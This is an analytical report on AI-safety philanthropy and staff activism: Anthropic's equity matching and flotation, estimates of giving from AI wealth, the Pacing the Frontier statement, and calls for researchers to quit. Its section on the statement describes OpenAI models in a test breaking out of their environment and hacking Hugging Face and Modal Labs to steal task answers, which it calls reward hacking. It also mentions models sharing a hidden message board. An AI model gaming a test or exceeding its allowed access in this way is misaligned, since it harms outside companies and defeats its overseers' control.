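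By the spring of 2022 One for the World had given 47 talks at 20 companies, some of them with Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income. The talks brought in about $605,000 in one-off gifts and $135,000 a year in regular ones, including employers' matching money. One Microsoft employee accounted for $412,000 of the one-off gifts, and the rest averaged about $4,100 per talk. That employee had already decided to give away their entire income of $400,000 a year but had no firm idea where to send it, so the talk probably changed who received the money rather than how much they gave.

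One for the World only passes on gifts to GiveWell's charities, which work on global health, so none of the money it handled went to AI safety. Its joint talks with Giving What We Can covered several causes and seemed to raise less, though those gifts were also harder to trace. One for the World suspected that a choice of causes made listeners want time to think, whereas they already expected a charity to ask them to help children. If so, AI-risk organisations would probably raise even less from the same audience, since they would have to explain the problem before asking for money.

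### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Moskovitz and Tuna have given AI-risk organisations far more than workplace groups ever raised. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts Coefficient Giving's total grants since 2014 at about $7 billion, nearly all of it from the couple's Facebook fortune. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the total at more than $8 billion. Both figures include grants for global health, animal welfare and other causes.

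The organisation began as GiveWell Labs, a project within GiveWell, and the couple relied on its staff to compare causes. The founders and early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, which according to TNW put them years ahead of other funders on AI safety. Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, joined to work on global health and was at first sceptical of the focus on AI, though he now thinks those early bets were good ones. AI-risk organisations therefore owed their largest source of money to a few researchers who took AI risk seriously and advised the couple on their giving.

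Most donations from that fortune still go to causes other than AI risk. Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, and about half of that is a one-off increase for GiveWell's recommended charities.

Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. They have not named the nonprofit.

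### How Anthropic matches its employees' shares

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and adds its own shares to those they give to charity, which is known as equity matching. Early employees could pledge up to half of their equity, and Anthropic would add three shares for each one they gave. For people hired later, it adds one share for each one given, on up to a quarter of their equity. The change seems to have come at the start of 2025, and people who had pledged on the old terms kept them. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports both ratios from documents that Anthropic filed for its flotation.

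The company says roughly half of its employees take part, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). That would be about 2,650 of its 5,300 staff, though the participation rate does not show how much each has pledged.

Employees can give through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that takes an irrevocable gift now and pays it out to charities later on the donor's advice. Anthropic works with several providers, including one called Daffy. Suppose that Lena, an invented engineer hired in 2023, has 40,000 shares that are fully hers:

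1. Lena pledges half of them, or 20,000.
2. Once the rules allow it, she transfers them to a donor-advised fund. The provider now owns them and Lena cannot take them back, but she gets the tax benefit straight away.
3. Anthropic adds 60,000 shares from a separate class called Class N.
4. The provider sells the shares when it can and holds or invests the proceeds.
5. Lena recommends charities, and the provider pays them. The law sets no deadline for this.

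The table compares her with Omar, who joined in 2026 and for simplicity has the same number of shares. Both give as much as the scheme will match, and shares are valued at the flotation price of $83 each.

| | Lena, hired in 2023 | Omar, hired in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Shares pledged | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Shares added by Anthropic | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Total for charity | 80,000 ($6.64 million) | 20,000 ($1.66 million) |
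| Shares kept | 20,000 ($1.66 million) | 30,000 ($2.49 million) |

In the United States, people who donate shares that have risen in value avoid the capital gains tax they would owe if they sold them. If tax took a third of the proceeds, Lena would have kept about $1.1 million from selling the 20,000 shares she donated. Charity receives six times that amount, before counting any deduction from her income tax. On the same assumption, charity receives three times what Omar gives up. Many people who had never heard a talk about effective giving would find these terms attractive, so the high participation is weak evidence that outreach worked.

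Anthropic also hired people who already cared about giving. Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog in 2010 about his donation the year before. His co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls that when they were doctoral students, the two discussed on a car journey which charitable causes could do the most good. Outreach may have influenced such people long before they had much money, but it is hard to tell how much less they would have given without it.

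The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* reports that OpenAI began letting staff donate shares about 18 months later than it had promised, according to a source, and gave them little time to take part. OpenAI had used the prospect of these donations to attract recruits, so the delay affected people who had planned their giving around them.

### The flotation and the founders' pledge

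On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 on 23 November.

Employees became rich on paper, but many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. Most shareholders face a lock-up, which bans them from selling for up to 180 days but could end sooner if Anthropic publishes its results for the first quarter of 2027 before then. As of early December 2026, most of the expected donations are therefore still promises, and their value changes every trading day.

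TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would attract about $53 billion in matching shares, or 2.3 for each one pledged. If the estimate is right, roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares came from people on the older three-for-one terms. At the flotation price, the gifts and the match would together be worth about $66 billion.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the flotation price. They can withdraw these pledges, unlike Lena's gift of shares to a donor-advised fund, which she cannot take back. According to Canelakes, the flotation documents call the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled on amounts, recipients or dates. They may have to wait up to a year to sell their shares, though some could become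 available after about 180 days.

A third pool of money belongs to the company rather than to its founders or staff, so a charity gains no claim on it by persuading an engineer to donate. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company has contributed 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the price on 23 November. Anthropic wholly owns the fund and says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and the company gives AI's effects on jobs as an example.

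The corporate fund, the founders' revocable promises and the matching scheme are easy to confuse because announcements tend to combine them. The Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports the company's statement that about 20 per cent of its shares would serve the public good. That figure combines all three.

### Where the estimate of $37 billion a year comes from

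The best-known forecast of giving from AI wealth comes from Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) calls the forecast "napkin math". She adds up three pools of money at May 2026 valuations and assumes that each pays out 10 per cent a year.

| Pool | Assumption | Total | Spending each year |
|---|---|---|---|
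| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | $220 billion | $22 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | $90 billion | $9 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An older estimate of $20–40 billion, raised to allow for growth | $60 billion | $6 billion |
| All three | | $370 billion | $37 billion |

Employees provide $6 billion of the $37 billion, so a campaign to win over engineers would compete for about a sixth of the total. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, provides well over half, and its own staff decide how to spend that money.

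The flotation allows a partial check of these figures. Ransohoff's total for employees is close to the $66 billion implied by TechCrunch's estimate at the flotation price, but she seems to have overestimated the founders' stake. If 80 per cent of their equity was worth $112 billion in a company valued at $1.5 trillion, they owned a little over 9 per cent of it, though the company's higher value more than made up for their smaller share.

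The 10 per cent rate is harder to check. Ransohoff notes that foundations pay out between 5 and 9 per cent a year on average, and donor-advised funds between 20 and 25 per cent. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich replies that rich people have tended to give only 1 or 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate the three pools would yield between $3.7 billion and $5.6 billion. These figures are probably too low, since Reich seems to mean a share of all their wealth, while Ransohoff counts money already intended for charity. Averages for donor-advised funds can also mislead, because some people empty their accounts within a few years and others leave them untouched for life.

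Ransohoff's higher estimate of about $100 billion a year is based on both companies doubling in value and donors spending 15 per cent. Berger has cited about $40 billion, but TNW points out that this is essentially Ransohoff's calculation, repeated by the head of an organisation likely to benefit. In the Asterisk discussion, Berger warned that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than people might infer from a single number.

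None of this money is reserved for AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a model that narrows the total in stages, allowing for when donors can sell, how fast they pay out and which causes they choose. The choice of causes is the hardest to guess. If employees spent $6 billion a year and a fifth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.2 billion, more than eight times what Coefficient Giving's technical safety team granted in 2025. If a twentieth went to AI safety, the field would receive $300 million, about twice that team's grants.

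### Competing for the same donors

Charities started preparing months before the flotation. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving posted advice in February 2026 telling organisations to expect more press attention if Anthropic money poured in, and to invest early in "high-integrity conduct". Another writer, Kaufman, argued that small donors should give sooner, since their money would make less difference once large sums arrived.

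AI-risk organisations have an advantage with Anthropic's staff, many of whom already know the subject and some of the people who work on it. They can also offer to choose where donors' money goes. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs pooled funds, whose managers combine many people's gifts and pick the recipients. Coefficient Giving now also looks for donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. Reich, usually a critic of large-scale philanthropy, thinks such intermediaries suit this group. In his experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Giving the money to an organisation that already employs specialists would let them do all three.

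Berger made his own case at that discussion, held in July 2026 by Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient Giving helps to fund, before an audience that included employees of AI companies. He expected new donors to follow the lead of organisations like his with well under half of their money. Ordinary wealth advisers want these clients too. Reich said they were urging newly rich Anthropic employees to put shares into donor-advised funds and decide later where to give. The funds' providers earn fees on the money they hold, so they have a reason to delay paying it out. Berger was less worried, and thought other tax rules for donors did more harm.

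Global health charities have a simpler request and better evidence of results. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. Recipients need mobile phones, so it raised investment to increase the supply. Its chief executive, Nick Allardice, co-wrote *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (Allardice and Goldberg, 2026), which tells the new donors that the system they are entering is broken. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* is a series of proposals for spending the money, including on vaccination and maternal and newborn health.

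Animal charities also expect to gain, because effective altruists often support them. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes a possible windfall for wild animals. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that he had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and expected "quite a bit" of new support for animals. He was not counting on it, because effective altruists had learned from the collapse of FTX not to rely too heavily on one funder.

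Some of the money will go to causes that none of these groups would have chosen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Money in a donor-advised fund also cannot pay for election campaigns, which makes it less useful to people who think new laws are the best protection against dangerous AI. At least one Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their equity later wondered whether the pledge was a mistake, because political giving might have done more good than the match and tax relief.

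Donors' choices can also become a political issue. After Anthropic announced its corporate fund, a former White House official, Taylor Budowich, circulated a remark from Amodei's 2010 post that an adult's death is perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Charity evaluators routinely make such comparisons when deciding which lives their money can save, but they sound cold to many voters. AI-risk organisations that take Anthropic money may also have to answer for its founders' opinions.

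### When AI shares pay for scrutiny of AI companies

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI asked two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, to help investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025 for research on controlling AI systems.

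The money behind Redwood's grant came mostly from Facebook, so the grant did not depend on the company under investigation. Future grants may well come from shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would then cut the budget for scrutiny just as the need for it grew. That would be true if a serious accident caused the fall, but not if disappointing sales did, because they would not make a company's models more dangerous. Funds can avoid much of the problem by selling their shares soon after the lock-up ends and buying steadier investments, though they would miss any later gains.

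A group's judgement is harder to protect, because donors can influence a field without giving anyone orders. Anthropic's employees share colleagues, sources of information and a financial interest in the company. If most of them prefer to fund tests and research that help AI companies build more carefully, groups that do such work will grow, while PauseAI, which wants a halt to AI development, will probably get little. Researchers who hope for a grant may notice this and choose milder questions.

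Anthropic's staff differ in their views, and some will fund the company's critics. But with sums this large, even a moderate shared preference could greatly affect small nonprofits. The effect should be visible within a few years. The worry will look justified if groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies grow much more slowly than other safety groups whose work is of similar quality.

An employee who pledges shares to charity still has an interest in their price. If an Anthropic engineer keeps 20,000 shares and pledges 80,000, a $10 fall in the price would cost her $200,000 and the charities she supports $800,000. Even an unselfish engineer could therefore hesitate to criticise the company, because a lower price would mean fewer grants for work she believes in.

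METR has the strictest safeguard among the groups discussed here. Its *Why donate?* states that METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR also says it has taken no funding from AI companies and discloses any remaining conflicts of interest in its reports. It does accept free use of the companies' models and needs their cooperation to study unreleased systems, so a company could still pressure it without giving it money.

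The ban also leaves some indirect ways to give. METR receives money from pooled funds, including Longview's. If an Anthropic engineer gave to such a fund and its managers chose METR themselves, the gift would arguably not be at the engineer's direction, though METR would still benefit from Anthropic's shares. Pooling helps because no single donor can punish METR for a critical report. But if most of a fund's donors worked at one company, its managers would have reason to keep them happy. Managers could publish what percentage of their money comes from each AI company's staff, and groups that assess those companies could set a fixed limit on that percentage.

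METR can turn donors away because it has many others, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small research group with two funders would find this much harder, and would probably do better to limit donations from any one company's staff than to ban them completely.

A donor who can still withdraw a promise has more power over a charity than one who has already paid. The co-founders' pledge gives them this power over any group that hopes for a share of the $112 billion, whether or not they intend to use it. They could give up much of this power by making the pledge legally binding and letting independent trustees choose the recipients. Employees who have moved shares into donor-advised funds can't take the money back, but they can still decide which groups get it and when.

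## Collecting staff signatures: the Pacing the Frontier statement of 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people, nearly all of them staff of frontier AI companies, signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help create ways of slowing AI development. They included some of the industry's most senior researchers. They signed even though people who work at these companies risk their standing there, and sometimes the value of their shares, when they criticise the industry in public. AI-risk organisations had spent years asking technical staff to change research topic, change jobs or give money, but this time they asked only for a signature.

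### The breach at Hugging Face

A week earlier, on 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which AI agents exploit real software flaws. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

*Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (The Decoder) and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describe how the models then broke into Hugging Face's live systems and took the answers to the tasks. The models first found a previously unknown flaw in a program that stored copies of software packages for the test environment, and gained wider access until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then identified Hugging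 Face as a possible source of the answers and broke in using stolen login details and further flaws.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training. The models were apparently trying to get a better score, so the episode is closer to reward hacking than to an attempt to gain power. A cleaning robot that switches off its own vision is another example of reward hacking.

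The breach probably brought the statement more signatures and attention, but it is unlikely to have prompted it. The statement does not mention the breach, and organisers would have had only a week to write a draft, discuss it with a company and collect more than a thousand names. Anthropic had raised the statement's main subject, AI systems that do AI research, on 4 June, when it called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause and disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its code.

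### Who organised the statement, and who worded it

The Decoder reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, "helped organize" the statement, which leaves room for other organisers. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* names the same two as the organisers, but Notebookcheck is not always accurate. It attributes a comment by Dawn Song of Meta to the researcher Ilya Sutskever. The two groups' involvement is fairly well supported, but how they divided the work is not public. Encode AI knows Washington well and takes credit for a provision in a US defence law that AI must never compromise nuclear safeguards.

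The best evidence about the drafting comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the language. He did not say which words it had changed. Because at least one employer had influenced the statement beforehand, it was not simply a message from staff to their employers.

It is less clear how the organisers checked that signers worked where they said they did. The list gives an employer for everyone, including those who withheld their names. The organisers also knew the real name of at least one pseudonymous signer, an OpenAI employee known online as roon, who wrote that he had signed with his real name but that the organisers thought "roon" was cooler. Neither fact shows that the organisers confirmed anyone's employment, for instance through a work email address. They also interpreted "employees of frontier AI companies" loosely,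 since the list includes a consultant to Anthropic and a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, though a few such cases hardly affect the total.

The organisers displayed senior names prominently. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement's website, shows 20 signers before a reader has to click for more. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, while nearly all the anonymous signers come at the end of the full list. When Sutskever and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg signed after the first day, the organisers placed them near the top. Press reports led with the same senior names. Dario Amodei was the only one of the four largest companies' chief executives to appear on the first day's list. He, Chris Olah and John Schulman had written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" together ten years earlier, so the campaign did not need to persuade them that AI could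 be dangerous.

### What share of staff signed

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the list from the first day, counts 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, or 24 per cent. The table compares the first day's signers with the number of people who gave each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Andrew Trask collected the LinkedIn figures the same day, and the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces them.

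| Company | Signers on 28 July | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (Google DeepMind only) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No figure | Well under 1% |

Google's share overstates how much of DeepMind signed, because the list labels all the company's signatories "Google", including those from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business. Google's signatories make up about 0.1 per cent of the nearly 200,000 people at its parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic's figure is more reliable, since the company's own count of about 5,300 staff also gives roughly one in ten.

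These shares are a minimum for staff support, because some supporters may never have seen the statement or may have feared the consequences of signing. Others may not have signed because they disagreed. The number of invitations would help to separate these explanations. The signatories would be more than half of 2,000 people invited, but about 6 per cent of 20,000. The shares also do not show how researchers and engineers differ from other staff, because recruiters and salespeople signed too.

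Anthropic's share may be higher because of whom it hires, or because its chief executive signed. Colleagues could have found it easier to sign, or harder to refuse, after he did. thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, because far more than 4 per cent of the best-known names had signed.

The *Pacing the Frontier* site listed 1,386 signatories by 19 September. About 82 per cent of that number had signed by the end of the first day, which suggests that the organisers collected most of the names privately before publication. The count reached 1,224 the next day, 1,293 on 30 July and, according to the software developer Willison, 1,324 in early August.

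### A request that opponents of a pause could sign

In one sentence, the signers ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Support" could mean money, diplomacy or only a speech. The government would help develop the tools, but nobody would have to use them. The statement gives no examples, but a technical tool might check how much computing power a rival is using to train models, and a governance tool might be a treaty with inspections. The phrase "automated AI development" is narrow, because a company could build a dangerous model without AI doing most of the research.

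The sentence sets no deadline, no level of AI ability at which development should slow, and no rule about who would decide, and it places no duty on the companies. The text above it warns that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but does not mention extinction. That text also says, without naming China, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

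thezvi attributes the broad support to three choices by the drafters: they asked for preparation instead of action, they wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and they did not spell out the worst outcomes. A person could therefore sign while thinking that development should continue at full speed for now. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a rushed one in a crisis.

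Others wanted much more, including Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". That may be true of most, but several public comments call for a slowdown, so the signatures cannot show how many staff favour one.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the drafters had conceded too much. He argued that if experts disagreed this widely about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which readers may take to mean the recent break-ins, while some signers mean that machines could replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it, because fewer people would have signed a plainer statement. Both may be correct, since the ambiguity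 helped the organisers gather signatures but made each signature less informative about the signer's views.

### The reasons signers gave

Seventy of the first 1,134 signers, or 6 per cent, added a public comment. The comments were voluntary, written in a personal capacity and visible to colleagues. They are useful testimony about those signers' reasons, but do not show what the other 94 per cent thought.

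Competition comes up most often. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear reaction and wrote that no one was willing to stop alone. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was making a catastrophe more likely by adding to the race. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams already had to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and would at some point face problems that needed more time.

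Some of the most informative comments describe changes at work. Nicholas Joseph leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic. He wrote that models did more of the work every month, including designing experiments, and that he did not know where this would level off. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, had written his own code a year earlier and now gave Claude high-level instructions instead. Both know this change first-hand, but they are less able to predict whether it will end in a loss of control, since nobody has seen that happen.

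Several people signed to let others know where they stood. Schulman hoped the statement would create "common knowledge" of the possible need to coordinate. Many engineers may privately favour a slowdown if rival companies join in, but believe that staff elsewhere would refuse. With more than a thousand names public, the signatories know about one another, and each knows that the others know. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible when people in China and the United States learned this about each other. Nearly all the signatories work for American companies, so the list can show only where people on the American side stand.

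Other signers worried about how a slowdown might be carried out, as well as about the dangers of AI. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many plans for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, and he wanted time to design a better plan. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced work into secrecy. Lauren Deason of Meta supported international cooperation but wanted a much clearer definition of "pacing".

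A few signers were far blunter than the statement. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, said it was "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Walker Smith of Meta called the Hugging Face breach a clear warning. The website puts Gao's comment first, and several news reports quoted it, so people who followed the story in the press probably thought signers were more alarmed than most of the comments suggest.

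### Earlier open letters

Earlier campaigns had shown that what a letter asks for affects who signs it. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, contrasts two letters from 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute's letter called for a six-month pause. In May, the Center for AI Safety's "Statement on AI Risk" called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not ask for any restriction. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to sign the first letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the second, although its warning was starker, apparently because they were more willing to warn of extinction than to promise a pause.

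Two later letters came from staff. In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, as The Hill describes it, current and former employees asked companies to stop using confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements to silence people with safety concerns. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed "We Will Not Be Divided" after Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reports that the signatories urged the leaders of both companies to refuse these uses too.

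| Statement | Organisers | Request | Signers and checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Prominent researchers and executives, by name | Company heads signed, but it had no specific measure for them to adopt |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Current and former staff | Companies should let staff raise concerns | 13, six of them anonymous | California protected some AI whistleblowers in a 2025 law, but the letter's influence is unclear |
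| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | People who said they had no ties to AI companies or political groups | Google and OpenAI should refuse the Pentagon's demands | More than 200 at an early count; organisers said they verified signatures and allowed anonymity | OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, at least | The US government should support work on tools for pacing | 1,134 on the first day, 267 of them anonymous; no published method of checking | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

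The two letters that made demands on employers attracted far fewer people. Just over 40 OpenAI employees had signed the February letter at the early count, against 330 on the first day in July. The letters had different subjects, and July's organisers had probably collected names for longer before publishing, but it is also safer to ask a government for help than to tell an employer to turn down a customer. Nearly half of the 13 "Right to Warn" signers hid their names, compared with about a quarter in July. That fits the same explanation, though 13 people are too few to prove much.

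The February letter also relied on common knowledge. It argued that the Pentagon could divide the companies only while staff at each did not know where staff at the other stood. But OpenAI's agreement shows that employees can find out they share a view and still have no power over the decision.

### Does company endorsement show success?

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the statement as companies soon after it appeared. Anthropic linked the statement to its own research from June. OpenAI said the world might eventually need to slow AI development, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and that Google did not immediately respond. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained the same day that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with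 doom", although Meta's chief scientist had signed the statement.

Supporters can see the endorsements as a success because two competitors publicly accepted that they might need to slow down, and both will later find it harder to oppose the tools needed to do so. Critics can answer that the companies gave nothing up, since OpenAI had helped with the wording and the work would fall to the government. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote of the companies' leaders, "They could just stop." It also reports the suspicion that large companies want rules that would keep out smaller ones.

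Sinofsky has a point, since OpenAI did pause some training on its own after the breach. But the statement is about the kind of slowdown that leaves a company a year behind, which would hurt it much more than a short pause after an embarrassing accident. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) partly answer him in *How to pace the US frontier*, arguing that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. A Chinese company that was good at its own research could still catch up.

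Endorsement alone does not show whether a company sincerely wanted a way to slow down or saw an easy way to look responsible. What the companies did once slowing down required a sacrifice is better evidence. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went well beyond the July request by calling for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers backed him, and Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports this warning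 and notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only days before.

The statement may have made these declarations easier, because leaders could see that their own staff and their rivals' staff would support them. But Amodei's first reason was how fast AI had advanced since the summer, and alarm about OpenAI had also grown. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, describes the discovery after the breach that OpenAI had spent months training models that could all use what amounted to a shared message board. Either development could have changed the leaders' minds without a petition. Anthropic's support is especially weak evidence of the campaign's effect, since the company had asked for much the same thing in June.

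The US government, which the signers were addressing, did less. In June President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary testing of frontier models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. His administration had also held back some releases but argued that international rules would weaken the United States against China. Representative Ted Lieu linked the statement to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch". On 3 September the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). In mid-September White found policymakers around the world still divided over how to respond.

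A government programme to develop and test the tools with other countries would be a much better sign of success than another company's endorsement.

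## Asking staff to quit, and the case for staying

Staff could sign the July statement without leaving their jobs. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked those who put safety first to quit. Public resignations were already common by then. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent people "loud quitting" OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week that February. They had decided to leave on their own, and Bengio was now asking others to do the same.

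### Bengio's letter

Transformer published the letter on 8 October. Bengio addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and began by saying that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that he believed what he needed to believe to carry on. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that somebody else would find a fix in time. He could no longer keep this up after ChatGPT came out.

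His argument to staff goes roughly as follows:

1. AI is becoming more capable much faster than he expected, and nobody knows how to control it.
2. Safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.
3. The chief executives admit the danger but do not act as if they could stop. Altman and Amodei had just given speeches to the UN Security Council that Bengio found very similar to his own.
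4. Each company says it must beat China, or rivals with worse morals. But no country or company is ready to build such systems safely.
5. Governments will probably not regulate in time, even though the companies are asking them to.
6. People who truly put safety first should therefore leave.

The last step also requires that either departures slow a company down or the people who leave do more good elsewhere. Bengio offers more support for the second. He asks leavers to work for LawZero or similar organisations without shareholders. He reports that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work that month, so engineers who joined it would have a well-funded employer.

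His main historical example supports his case less well. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. That failure is a good reason to want an agreement between rivals, but a few hundred resignations would not amount to such an agreement.

The confession is probably the most persuasive part of the letter, because Bengio accuses himself before he asks anything of his readers. He also says he is not judging those who stay. An engineer who enjoys the work and the salary has a selfish motive for believing that the job reduces risk, but may still be right. Bengio has a motive too, since he needs staff. It took a product launch to move him, which suggests a limit to what letters can do, and readers like him may pay more attention to the summer's break-ins than to his advice.

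### Protests at the office door

Campaigners had been making demands outside company offices for some time. PauseAI protested at Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, accusing the company of breaking a promise about safety reporting. Stop AI, a smaller group that wants a permanent ban on superhuman AI, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a Stop AI activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic. He called on its employees, managers and directors to stop what they were doing. Michaël Trazzi started another outside Google DeepMind a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked only that Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other companies did too. Neither company met the strikers' demands.

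As with the July statement, an employee could support Trazzi's request without wanting DeepMind to stop alone, but only Hassabis could grant it. Reichstadter asked ordinary staff to stop work, but he had no job to offer them and suggested no specific smaller step. A hunger strike can show an engineer how seriously a stranger takes the danger, but it gives little help to someone who already agrees and is wondering what to do.

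### What the people who left have said

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He told New York Magazine that a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year made up his mind. Some of those involved no longer expected governments to regulate in time, and thought international cooperation even less likely. Coxon had assumed that all of society would be taking the problem seriously by this stage. He also feared the next models, which might produce research ideas as good as his own.

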